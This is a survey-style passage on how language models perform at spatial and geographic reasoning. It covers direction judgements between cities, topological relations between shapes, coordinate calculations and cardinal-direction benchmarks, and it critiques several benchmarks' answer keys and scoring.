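People also misjudge where places are, and one of the best-known mistakes concerns Reno, Nevada. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego, California, to draw a line showing the direction to Reno. Most drew it pointing north-east, but Reno is north-west of San Diego, about 760 kilometres further north and 240 kilometres further west.

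Stevens and Coupe's explanation was that people don't remember the position of every city relative to every other. They remember which state a city is in and how the states lie, and work out the rest:

1. Nevada is east of California.
2. Reno is in Nevada, and San Diego is in California.
3. Reno is therefore east of San Diego.

Most of California is west of most of Nevada, but California slants towards the south-east, so San Diego, at its southern end, is further east than Reno, in Nevada's western corner. Judging where cities lie from where their states lie saves a lot of memory and usually works. Psychologists call the error it sometimes causes hierarchical bias, because the larger region distorts the judgement about the places inside it.

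Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same error. They had reason to expect it even if models have no mental maps, because models learn from text written by people whose mental maps are distorted. The researchers wrote 14 questions about well-known cities. In seven, judging by the cities' larger regions would give the wrong answer, and in the other seven it wouldn't. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered each question ten times, each time in a new conversation. The models had to choose among north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, and to give "just the direction, nothing else".

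| From and to | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | north-west | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | north-east |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | north-east | 0 | 10 | 0 | north-west |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | south-east | 3 | 1 | 0 | north-east |
| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | south-east | 0 | 0 | 0 | north-east |
| Rome to Philadelphia | south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 | north-west |
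| Minneapolis to Chicago | south-east | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |

On the seven misleading questions, GPT-3.5 was right 16% of the time, GPT-4 33% and Llama 2 only 7%. On the others, all three scored between 86% and 89%. (The overall scores in the paper are slightly too low. GPT-4 got 83 of 140 answers right, which is 59.3%, but the paper has 55.3%, apparently from dividing by 150.)

GPT-3.5 beat the stronger GPT-4 on the Reno question. The question is now a poor test because Reno and San Diego are the textbook example of this bias, so a model may have seen the right answer in training, along with an explanation of why people get it wrong.

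Hierarchical bias explains only part of the gap of more than 50 points between the two sets of questions. The misleading pairs also tend to lie closer to a compass axis. The line from Portland to Toronto runs only four degrees south of due east, and the one from Rome to Philadelphia only two degrees south of due west. The natural answers are "east" and "west", but neither is an allowed answer. Fulman and colleagues noticed that accuracy tended to fall as these angles shrank, and that most wrong answers still had the nearest main direction right.

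Over such distances, the direction also depends on how one measures it. Toronto is south of Portland in latitude, but the shortest route over the curved Earth leaves Portland at a bearing of about 78 degrees, slightly north of due east, before it bends south. By that measure, "north-east" is the better answer. "North-west" is likewise the better answer for Rome to Philadelphia and for Monaco to Chicago, another of the misleading pairs. These three questions account for 90 of the 210 answers on misleading pairs, and the models got all 90 wrong according to the answer key.

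Most people who ask whether Toronto is north or south of Portland mean latitude, so the answer key is reasonable, and flight paths seem unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's answers. Without the three disputed pairs, GPT-4 gets 23 of 40 answers right, GPT-3.5 gets 11 and Llama 2 gets 5. These scores are still well below those on the ordinary questions, so some bias remains, but GPT-4's gap is about half as large. That gap also depends on only four pairs, two of which GPT-4 always got right and two of which it nearly always got wrong.

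The Portland question separates having a fact from using it. When the researchers asked for coordinates, GPT-4 gave the correct ones for both cities, which show that Toronto's latitude is lower, yet it placed Toronto to the north. The instruction to give only the direction may have contributed to the error, because it left the model no room to recall the coordinates first and compare them.

### The same questions in 2026

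Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, reran an extended, 22-question version of this test on GPT-4.1. On the ten questions about hierarchical bias, GPT-4.1 got seven right from the cities' names alone and all ten when the prompt also gave their coordinates. On four questions about continents that people wrongly imagine side by side, such as Europe and North America, it went from two right to four. Adding coordinates removed all of these errors, which means that the model understood the direction words and could compare two positions, but failed to use the right positions when it saw only names.

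The other eight questions tested two further human biases, and GPT-4.1 got none of them right in either form. Truong and colleagues attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but a fault in the questions or the answer key looks more likely, because the same model scored 97.5% in their study on a harder task of the same kind, computing exact bearings from coordinates. The one example they print asks whether Toronto is north-east or north-west of Portland, and neither option is the answer that Fulman and colleagues counted as correct.

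They also ran a much larger test of directions between named cities on the same continent, such as from Mikkeli to Sosnovka, with north, south, east and west as the options. Fourteen models averaged 51.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 58.5%, GPT-4.1 scored 64.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was far ahead with 87.2%. Most of the reasoning models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these scores are probably lower than the models could achieve.

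The answer key is again a problem. In a companion task that supplied coordinates, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at computing bearings but only 70.7% at choosing among the same four directions. A model that can compute the bearing should easily pick the nearest direction. One printed example goes from a point on the equator in East Africa to a point in Portugal, about 40 degrees further north and 43 degrees further west. The key accepts only "west", but the benchmark's own formula gives a bearing of 321 degrees, which is closer to north. If many questions are like this one, a model with perfect knowledge would score well below 100% on the named cities too.

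### Well and poorly documented places

Nearly all the places in the tests so far are American or British. *LimoBench* (2026) draws all 82 of its questions from West Lafayette, Indiana. Fulman and colleagues warned that models might do worse on small towns and in poorer countries, which appear less often in training text. Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, describe both the training text and the models' output as skewed towards western and affluent countries.

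The regional scores in *GPSBench* support this for one task and contradict it for another. Models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates in one task and give the direction between two named cities in the other.

| Region | Naming the city at given coordinates | Direction between named cities |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 14.7% | 48.1% |
| Western Europe | 11.0% | 53.7% |
| Africa | 4.5% | 55.8% |
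| East Asia | 3.8% | 44.6% |
| South Asia | 2.6% | 56.5% |

Models named North American cities more than five times as often as South Asian ones, yet they judged directions between South Asian cities slightly better than between North American ones. The faulty key may have blurred real differences. Another explanation is that the cities in each pair were between 200 and 3,000 kilometres apart, so a rough idea of each position was often enough to judge the direction. Models usually know roughly where a city is. When they failed to name the exact city, they still got the country right about 80% of the time.

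*MultiGlobeQA* is the broadest test of this question, with 46,060 questions on 201 countries and territories, which Böckling and colleagues grouped by national income. Without outside help, most of the nine models did worse on low-income countries. When the models were given the relevant facts, the gap widened and all nine did worse on those countries, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the only cause. The facts seem to have helped more with questions about rich countries, and it isn't obvious why. Part of the difference may come from the mix of questions, which was not the same for rich and poor countries because one of the three databases behind the test covers mainly the United States. The test exists in 17 languages, but the language of the question made little difference.

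Other studies also differ on geographic bias. Bao and colleagues found severe geographic biases among 18 models on questions about cities. But in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open models on questions linking 289 cities in 217 countries to their time zones, and found no clear relation between accuracy and region. Knowing which country a city is in is often enough to work out its time zone or its direction from a distant city. The regional gap seems to be widest where a model needs the exact position of a small place, for example to tell which of two neighbouring villages is further north.

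## Relations computed from coordinates and shapes

A model that receives the coordinates of two places has to calculate how they are related. Calculations from coordinates range from comparing two latitudes to finding the area of a region on a curved surface. A little-known village should be no harder than Paris, because the model doesn't have to remember where either one is. In *GPSBench*, Truong and colleagues found that scores for computing distances varied only from 74.6% to 83.3% across ten world regions, a much smaller relative gap than in naming cities.

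### Moving one corner

Here are two rectangles in WKT:

```
A  POLYGON((0 0, 4 0, 4 3, 0 3, 0 0))
B  POLYGON((4 0, 7 0, 7 3, 4 3, 4 0))
```

Two questions settle how they are related.

1. Do the interiors share any point? Every point inside A has a first coordinate below 4, and every point inside B has one above 4, so they don't. This rules out "overlaps", "within", "contains" and "equals".
2. Do the boundaries share any point? A's right side and B's left side both run from (4 0) to (4 3), so they do. This rules out "disjoint".

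The answer is "touches", and the DE-9IM string is FF2F11212, the same as for Germany and Austria.

If B's corner (4 3) moves to (3 3), B's left side leans into A and passes through x = 3.33 at height 2, so the point (3.8 2) is inside both shapes. Since (1 1) is only in A and (6 1) is only in B, neither shape contains the other, and the answer becomes "overlaps". Moving the same corner to (5 3) instead would keep the answer at "touches", but the shapes would meet only at (4 0).

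This example is easy because a straight line separates the two interiors. Real outlines have bays and corners, so a program has to check whether any side of one shape crosses any side of the other. Two outlines with 1,000 sides each have a million pairs of sides to check. Looking for repeated coordinates can miss a shared edge. If B's left side ran from (4 1) to (4 2), the shapes would still share an edge, but no coordinate pair would appear in both lists.

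### GPT-4 and the map of Madison

Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, tested models on real shapes from Madison, Wisconsin, including roads, land parcels and census areas. The models had to choose among seven of the OGC's relation names, with "within" and "contains" redefined to exclude equal shapes. Each possible combination of a relation and two types of shape (point, line or polygon) had 40 test pairs. Guessing at random among the relations possible for each pair of types would get 26% right.

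The researchers removed some shortcuts to the answer. They always placed disjoint shapes close together, and they added extra points along the sides of equal lines and polygons so that equal shapes had different text representations.

They compared two ways of using a language model for this task. In the first, they put the WKT in a prompt and asked for the relation. In the second, they used an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, and trained an ordinary statistical classifier to predict the relation from the two shapes' lists.

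| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, with solved examples | 66.6% |
| Embeddings and a trained classifier | 63.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, with examples that show the steps | 62.7% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, best prompt | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, best prompt | 47.9% |

Of the GPT models, only GPT-4 averaged over 60%, although the paper's abstract attributes that result to "GPT models". The classifier's score is not comparable with the others as a measure of reasoning, because the classifier learned from 160 labelled pairs of each kind.

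Asking GPT-4 for intermediate steps made it slightly worse. The examples that showed these steps followed a decision tree whose first step is to determine whether the interiors of the two shapes intersect. Ji and colleagues found that models often got this first step wrong, and the error carried through to the answer.

Accuracy on a relation depended heavily on the types of shape being compared. In the formal definitions, the boundary of a line is its two ends, so a bus stop at the end of a road touches the road, while one halfway along is within it. GPT-4 often answered "within" when a point touched a line or polygon, or when a line touched a polygon. It made this mistake less often with two polygons or two lines.

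"Overlaps" was usually easier for two polygons than for two lines. With lines, GPT-4 rarely recognised it and often answered "crosses", "equals" or "touches". Two lines overlap if they run together for a stretch and cross if they meet only at a point between their ends, but ordinary English uses the two words loosely. GPT-4's wrong answers were on average only 1.2 to 1.3 steps from the correct relation in the conceptual neighbourhood. Ji and colleagues interpret the errors as a sign that GPT-4 followed everyday usage. That seems right for "within" and "touches", but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed to identify whether two interiors meet.

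### Drawing shapes and reversing relations

GPT-4 did better at drawing shapes than at naming relations. Given one shape and a relation, it produced a suitable second shape 76.3% of the time without examples. It often built the new shape from the coordinates of the old one, which works well for drawing a polygon that contains a given point. It had more trouble drawing a point within a given polygon, probably because a copied corner lies on the polygon's boundary rather than inside it. It also tended to treat a line that returns to its starting point as a filled area. In 223 of 391 queries with such lines, its answer would have been correct if the line had been a polygon.

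Ji and colleagues conclude that GPT properly understands converse relations, but their evidence is weak. It comes from a search test in which the embedding model turned a query and the candidate shapes into lists of numbers and ranked the shapes by similarity. When the query asked for a shape "which A contains", the right one was among the first five results 13.1% of the time. When the researchers reversed the relation themselves and asked for a shape "which is within A", the figure was 21.9%. The two queries mean the same thing, so a system that handled converses well should have scored the same on both.

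### From everyday phrases to formal relations

The prompts in the last part of the study contained no coordinates. The researchers collected 866 statements about places in Wisconsin, Texas and California from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and computed the true relations between the places from their outlines. They then asked GPT-4 ten times to translate each common phrase into a formal relation.

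GPT-4 always turned "share border with" into "touches" and "is home to" into "contains". For "is an enclave of", it gave the expected answer, "touches", only once. It usually chose "within", following the everyday reading in which Lesotho is inside South Africa. Telling GPT-4 that both places were polygons raised its accuracy on "extend into" from 42% to 71%, but such hints made no difference to accuracy for many phrases and lowered it for a few.

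Some of the expected answers were impossible to work out from the sentence alone. For example, the City of Shullsburg, Wisconsin, fills a hole in the Town of Shullsburg, so the two touch but the city is not within the town. GPT-4 got no credit for translating "is within" as "within" in such cases, though any reader without a map would do the same.

### Later models on nearly the same task

The Madison scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on shapes from six cities, written in GeoJSON, another text format that lists coordinates. The 4,200 questions cover 28 relations, including topology, directions, distances and orderings. GPT-6 Astra got 96.4% right without answer options. Kimi K3, an open model, got 89.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.1%, and the weakest model, InternVL3-8B, got 29.3%.

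GPT-6 Astra's real accuracy was probably higher. In 150 of the questions, the model had to put roads in vertical order, but the GeoJSON didn't include which road passes over which. If GPT-6 Astra guessed as well on these as the nine models did on average, it got about 99% of the others right.

The models' average error rates also show that recognising a relation and producing it are different tasks. In the editing task, a model had to move, turn or resize one shape until the relation held.

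| Relation | Wrong when choosing among four answers | Wrong when editing a shape |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Touching | 7.3% | 71.2% |
| Disjointness | 8.4% | 47.3% |
| Overlap | 27.6% | 39.6% |
| Containment | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| Boundary coverage | 53.6% | 34.6% |

Touching was one of the easiest relations for models to recognise but the hardest in this table to produce. It has to be exact, because a shape that stops slightly short is disjoint and one that goes slightly too far overlaps. GPT-4's task in Madison was easier because it could draw any shape. The averages include several small models, while GPT-6 Astra completed 97.6% of all edits.

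Boundary coverage was the hardest of these relations to recognise, which fits the trouble models had with "covers" and "covered by" for American states and time zones. In this test the models were given the exact shapes, so missing geographic knowledge can't explain the difficulty.

### What an exact distance requires

The shapes in those tests lie on a flat grid. Latitudes and longitudes refer to a curved surface, where the shortest route between two points follows a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the Earth. *GPSBench* computes its length with the haversine formula:

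d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. The latitudes are φ₁ and φ₂, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude.

One question asks for the distance from Djenné in Mali (13.90608, −4.55332) to Parbhani in India (19.26855, 76.77081).

- The latitudes differ by 5.36247 degrees and the longitudes by 81.32413 degrees.
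- Half the difference in latitude is 2.681 degrees, and its squared sine is 0.00219.
- The cosines of the two latitudes are 0.97069 and 0.94398.
- Half the difference in longitude is 40.662 degrees, and its squared sine is 0.42458.
- The sum under the root is 0.00219 + 0.97069 × 0.94398 × 0.42458 = 0.39124.
- Its square root is 0.62549, and the arcsine of that is 0.67576 radians.
- Multiplying by 2 × 6,371 gives 8,610.5 kilometres, which matches the answer key.

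A model without a calculator has to find five values of trigonometric functions and a square root, then multiply the results correctly. But the benchmark's stated tolerance for distances is 5%, or about 430 kilometres here. Rounding each factor to two decimals gives about 8,500 kilometres, and treating the map as flat, with east-west distance shrunk to suit the average latitude, gives about 8,690. Both are within the tolerance, so a correct answer to this question doesn't prove that a model used spherical geometry. The formula itself can be off by up to 0.5%, because the Earth isn't a perfect sphere.

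### The operations that fail in GPSBench

Nine of the benchmark's 17 tasks supply coordinates and require no knowledge of places. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier on them. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score on these nine tasks, 84.4%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 76.7%. The average was 57.8%.

| Operation | Average of 14 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
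| Smallest box around several points | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Distance | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Changing the notation of coordinates | 88.3% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Bearing | 77.6% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Nearest of four compass directions | 53.6% | 47.5% | 70.7% |
| Simplifying a route | 42.2% | 46.0% | 96.3% |
| Conversion to a flat map grid | 39.3% | 59.0% | 90.8% |
| Point part of the way along a route | 16.1% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
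| Area of a polygon | 11.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |

Models did worst on operations with many dependent steps. When asked for the area of a region with corners in four Australian places, GPT-4.1 named the right method, wrote "Approximate calculation yields" and gave 2,200,000 square kilometres. The correct area is 371,518 square kilometres. Models failed in a similar way when converting coordinates to a map grid. In Web Mercator, the grid that most online maps use, they usually got the horizontal coordinate right, which takes one multiplication. Most of the errors were in the vertical coordinate, which needs a tangent and a logarithm.

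Some of the low scores are due to strict marking. When asked for the midpoint of a route from Chicago to Achaguas in Venezuela, GPT-4.1 gave a point about 8 kilometres from the correct one. The answer was marked wrong because the tolerance was 0.01 degrees, or roughly one kilometre, even though the route is over 4,000 kilometres long. Scores on the distance questions would probably have been much lower if they had been marked as strictly.

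The 88% figure probably understates how well the models change notation, for example from degrees, minutes and seconds to decimal degrees, because most of GPT-4.1's errors on this task were differences in precision, such as "30" in place of "30.0". In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026), researchers addressed this kind of problem by checking 15–20% of 5,214 answers by hand, so that an unexpected format wouldn't count as a reasoning error.

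The published scores aren't all calculated the same way either. Truong and colleagues describe the score for numerical tasks as 100% minus the average percentage error, but they use fixed tolerances when discussing individual answers. All ten regional scores for distance are below the overall average of 90.6%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations. The table is useful for its order of difficulty but not for small differences between rows.

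Training on the benchmark's training questions improved Qwen3-30B, an open model, on some operations and made it worse on others. Its score rose from 0% to 25.9% on polygon areas and from 6.4% to 25.3% on points along a route, but fell from 90.5% to 78.2% on bearings.

### Names, coordinates or learned vectors

Tests that use place names are hard to compare with tests that use coordinates when the questions differ. In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) propose SpatialEval, a benchmark in which only the description of the place changes. Each question has a slot for every place, as in "What is the distance between <0> located at … and <1> located at …?" The slot can hold a name, a list of coordinates or a learned vector.

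A learned vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a separate program, the encoder, is trained to compute from a shape and its position. Another component converts this list into the form the language model uses to represent a word, so a whole county takes up a single token. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions using these vectors. For comparison, they trained another copy with coordinates written as text.

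Two of the tasks have scores that are easy to interpret. In one, the model identifies which of four roads, buildings or other places in Beijing or Los Angeles is nearest to a fifth. In the other, it identifies the topological relation between American states or counties. The first column of scores shows the average of the four published results for the nearest-place task.

| Model and input | Nearest place | Topological relation |
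|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, names | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1, coordinates | 69% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, names | 21% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coordinates | 74% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on coordinates | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on vectors | 84% | 87% |
| Small network reading the vectors directly | 96% | 97% |

When given only place names, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than guessing among the four options on the nearest-place task. The places are local streets and buildings, which the models evidently couldn't locate from memory. Adding coordinates roughly tripled both scores. Coordinates helped much less with states and counties, and Gemini's score fell slightly. This may be because states and counties are better known and have long, irregular outlines.

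Qwen3-8B did far better with the vectors than with coordinates as text. Chu and colleagues conclude that text has inherent limits for representing space and that their model reasons geometrically. The last row of the table suggests a more modest explanation. A small network with no language model could extract the correct answers from the vectors 96% or 97% of the time, so the encoder had already computed most of the geometry. Qwen3-8B had to learn to interpret the encoder's output and lost some accuracy in doing so.

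The prompts also put text at a disadvantage by requiring an answer with no working. The distance prompt, for example, required "only a single numeric value". GPT-5.1's average errors on that task were in the thousands, in the units of the input, whereas in *GPSBench*, where it could write out its calculations, it scored 99.9% on distances. The tasks differ, since SpatialEval's task is to find the distance to the nearest part of a road, which takes more steps than the distance between two points. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's results on GeoJSON are hard to reconcile with an inherent limit on how well models can reason about coordinates given as text.

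The vectors clearly save time. On the same kind of distance question, Qwen3-8B took 140 seconds and generated nearly 4,000 tokens when it reasoned from coordinates, compared with two seconds and 31 tokens when it used vectors.

### Whether these are tests of arithmetic

One view is that the tests in this section mostly measure arithmetic, so a low score is weak evidence about a model's spatial understanding. A person who knows the haversine formula understands distance even if they can't multiply five-digit decimals in their head.

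Language models can reason sensibly about spatial relations that they fail to compute accurately. *Can Large Language Models Integrate Spatial Data?* (2025) describes a task in which models matched pavements with the roads they run beside. The models sensibly looked for lines that were close together and nearly parallel, but failed to compute the distances and angles. When the prompt supplied those figures, the models only had to check them against reasonable limits. In tests by Ren and colleagues, nine models gave a bearing to within one degree 39% of the time, but chose the correct bearing from four options 66% of the time. If they had guessed among the four whenever they couldn't compute the bearing, they would have scored only 54%, so they often had a rough idea of the direction.

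Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the topological errors nearly as well. Deciding whether rectangles A and B touch only requires seeing that 4 lies between 3 and 5. Calling a point at the end of a road "within" the road misapplies a definition, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix that. Weak arithmetic doesn't excuse every numerical error either. GPT-4.1's area for the Australian polygon is more than a quarter of the country's, although the polygon's four corners lie in a fairly narrow strip near the east coast, between Tasmania and Queensland. A rough sketch would be enough to show that this area is too large, and noticing such an error is surely part of understanding space.

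Removing the written working also fails to isolate spatial understanding. *NoReGeo* (2026) tests whether more than 45 models can answer geometry questions without intermediate steps. This prevents long calculations, but a model could still answer wrongly because it got the arithmetic wrong without writing it out. Questions with small whole numbers, like those in the example of A and B, would better separate spatial understanding from arithmetic, because almost any current model can do the arithmetic they require.

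The distinction matters less to someone who only needs the right answer, because mapping software can do the calculation. With such tools, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on *LimoBench* rose from 3.1% to 99.3%. The tools also supplied map data, so the gain doesn't measure how much of the original failure was due to arithmetic.

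## Compass directions and chains of directions

Directions can be worked out from a verbal description without coordinates or real places. For example, if a hiker walks east to a bridge and then north to a chapel, the chapel is northeast of the starting point. Researchers have built three kinds of task on this idea. In a scene task, the model reads about one situation, such as a walk beside a lake, and must give the direction of something in it. In a composition task, the model is given two relations between three places and must find every relation that could hold between the first and the last. In a chain task, it is given up to 100 linked statements and must work out how the two ends of the chain are related.

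### Walking along a lake shore

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) tested models with two sets of questions. They wrote the small set with help from ChatGPT. It has 100 questions, each answered by north, south, east or west. One asks which way you are facing when you watch the sun set. They tested eight models: three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of GPT-4, two of Gemini, and Claude 3 Opus. All eight scored above 80% on this set.

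All the models tested failed one question, about a stadium with a north-facing entrance and a VIP section on the left side. They answered "west", which is right for someone looking out, but the answer key has "east" because it assumes someone walking in.

The large set has 5,760 questions built from six templates.

| Scene | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Walking south along the east shore of a lake, which way is the lake? | west |
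| Lake, turning round | The same, but the walker turns to head back | west |
| Park | Walking south along the east side of a park, which way is the bandstand in the centre? | west |
| Road | Walking east along the south side of a road that runs east to west, which way is the road? | north |
| Island | Walking south along the east shore of an island, which way is the sea? | east |
| Island, turning round | The same, but the walker turns to head back | east |

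Each template has eight headings, two sides for each heading, ten ways of moving and six subjects, from "I am" to "They are".

In the lake question with the turn, neither the walking direction nor the turn affects the answer. Someone on the east shore has the water to the west, whether they walk north or south. When they turn round, the lake moves to their other side, but it is still to the west because compass directions don't turn with the walker. The answer is always the opposite of the shore they are on. On an island, the answer is the same as the shore, because the sea lies outside it.

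Random guessing would score 12.5%. A program that always answered with the opposite of the named shore or side would score 66.7%, getting the lake, park and road questions right and the island questions wrong. All eight models scored between these two baselines, from 25% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 59.5% for the newest GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The prompt may have hurt some models' performance. It asked for only the answer and ended with "No yapping," so models without hidden reasoning had to answer without working through the question first.

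*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) compared 28 models on the template questions. OpenAI's o1 scored highest at 92%, followed by DeepSeek's reasoning model at 84% and GPT-4.5 preview, which doesn't reason at length, at 83%. Mistral Small, the best model that could run on a laptop, scored 41%. By then, most models scored 90% or more on the small set.

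### Which way is the road?

The models had by far the most trouble with the road questions. "In which direction is the road?" can mean where the road lies from the walker or which way it runs. In 2024, about a fifth of the answers to these questions gave the road's course, such as "east-west". All eight models failed on 628 of the 5,760 questions, of which 368 were about roads and another 227 involved turning round.

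GPT-4.5 preview got all 960 road questions wrong and the other 4,800 right. Cohn and Blackwell found this suspicious and wondered whether the model had trained on their benchmark, but leaked answers should have helped with the roads too. It seems more likely that GPT-4.5 consistently took the question to be about which way the road runs. It answered with a direction along the road in 91% of cases and with a pair such as "north-south" in the rest. Cohn and Blackwell accept that the wording is ambiguous, but doubt that this alone explains the low scores.

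Around nine in ten of o1's errors were on the road questions, the only template with two reasonable readings. It got 55% of those questions right and 92% overall, so it must have scored about 99% on the other five templates.

### Changes that should make no difference

Some models' scores varied with the mode of travel and the grammatical subject in the question, although neither affects the answer. In 2024, models did best with "You are" and worst with the third person. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on walking and hiking than on unicycling, racing and driving, and better with "he is" than with "she is". The differences were mostly small.

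The compass direction had a larger effect, although rotating a scene doesn't change the reasoning required. Each of the eight directions is the right answer to 720 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" 138 times when the answer was south, but made the opposite mistake only ten times. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west, and never the reverse. Other models favored the opposite directions, and Cohn and Blackwell have no good explanation for this.

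In 2025, the most common error for five models was to give the opposite direction, as they would if they confused lakes with islands. For 11 others, the most common error was to be off by 90 degrees, and Cohn and Blackwell concluded that the lake-island confusion was not systematic. But the walker's heading is at right angles to the correct answer in every template, so a model that repeats the heading will be off by 90 degrees.

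Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* The model scored 4.4%, well below chance. In 72% of its wrong answers, it repeated a direction from the question, usually the heading, which comes first.

### A perfect score from a small model

Andreakis and colleagues trained the same small model further on new questions with different wording, such as one about Linda "promenading" along the north border of a blue square. It then answered all 5,760 questions correctly, as did three other models with up to two billion parameters.

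In earlier experiments, Andreakis and colleagues trained Gemma on only the plain lake questions. It then got nearly all the other lake, park and road questions right and every island question wrong, apparently because it had learned to reverse the named side. The final version made five errors shortly before it reached 100%, all about someone unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road. The researchers conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and doesn't work out where things are.

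A perfect score on this test is weak evidence of spatial reasoning, because a model can get one by reversing the side in every question except those about the sea. The skill also transferred poorly between tasks. Gemma scored at most 14.4% on the scenes after training on chains of directions, and 7.2% after training on compositions. Training on scenes barely changed its score on chains.

### Two calculi with one name

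The result of composing two directions depends on whether places are treated as points or regions, and the calculi for both cases are called "cardinal direction calculus" (CDC).

The point-based calculus has nine relations: the eight compass directions and 0 for "in the same place". N means due north, while NE covers every direction between due north and due east. Each relation therefore combines an east–west position with a north–south position, and the two can be composed separately.

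Suppose that x is NE of y, and y is S of z.

1. On the east–west axis, x is east of y, and y is level with z. So x is east of z.
2. On the north–south axis, x is north of y, but y is south of z. So x may be north of z, level with it or south of it.

The composition is {NE, E, SE}. Whenever the two premises give opposite directions on an axis, the direction on that axis is undetermined. As a result, 49 of the 81 cells in the composition table have a single possible answer, 28 have three and four have all nine.

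In *QSTRBench*, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 questions about this calculus correctly under strict scoring. Older and smaller models could fail on very simple cases. Cohn and Blackwell report that four models, including GPT-4o, failed to infer the relation between x and z when x is N of y and y is N of z.

The region-based calculus uses the nine tiles around a region's bounding rectangle and allows more possible answers. If x is east of y, and y lies within the east–west extent of z, x may lie within that extent too. Only 25 of the 81 cells have a single answer when each region lies within one tile.

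In tests by Gardelakos and colleagues, o3 averaged a Jaccard score of 99.66% on this calculus when the prompt included the definitions, far above its scores with invented names or no definitions. They asked for each of the 81 compositions three times, and o3's total shortfall across those 243 answers was worth less than one fully correct answer. Grok 3 mini scored lowest of the seven models, at 89.13%, only ten points above the score from treating the regions as points.

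Models tend to use more output tokens on questions about intermediate directions, such as north-east, than on questions about the four main ones. This held for o1 and other reasoning models on the scenes, and for Kimi K2 on the point-based calculus. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that an intermediate direction is a composition of two main directions, so a question about it takes two steps of reasoning rather than one. To reverse south-west, for example, a model has to reverse both south and west.

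The names could also contribute, since "south-west" is made of two words. When the relations had nonsense names, Kimi K2 showed the same pattern less clearly, and south became an exception. In 2025 Cohn and Blackwell proposed testing languages such as Finnish and Estonian, where the intermediate directions have their own names.

### StepGame and its faults

Zhengxiang Shi, Qiang Zhang and Aldo Lipani published StepGame, the best-known test of longer chains, in 2022. In each question, the model must work out the direction between two objects from a story of one to ten shuffled sentences, such as "J is at O's 6 o'clock". A harder version adds irrelevant sentences.

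Many of the published answers don't match their stories. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 14 of the 214 crowdsourced sentence templates were wrong, several because they swapped the two objects. These templates affected 7.6% of the one-sentence questions and 54.3% of the ten-sentence ones, so the longest chains looked harder than they were. Li and colleagues corrected ten templates and removed the sentences that used the other four.

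The "ten-step" label is also misleading. Cohn and Blackwell point out that these questions need up to ten steps. If the path loops back to an object it has already passed, the question can be answered in fewer.

Li and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4's answers to the corrected questions by guiding its reasoning. With guided steps, the model finds a sentence about the current object, restates it as a simple relation and updates a pair of coordinates, starting from (0, 0). With guided search, it first builds the chain of objects by proposing possible next links, rating whether each partial chain can reach the target, and keeping the best three.

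| Sentences to combine | GPT-4, plain prompt | Guided steps | Guided search and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% | not tested |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| 7 | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| 10 | 25% | 65% | 95% |

With guided search, GPT-4 averaged 90% on chains of three to ten sentences. There were only 20 questions of each length, so a single answer changes the score for that length by five percentage points.

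*Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the hardest part is linking the shuffled sentences, not the spatial reasoning. This fits the results for GPT-4 but not for the weaker models. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the chains that GPT-4 had built, it still averaged only 34%.

### Up to 100 sentences

*DecompSR* avoids StepGame's shortcuts. Its stories follow a random walk on a grid that never visits the same place twice, so answering requires every step. The chains have between one and 100 steps.

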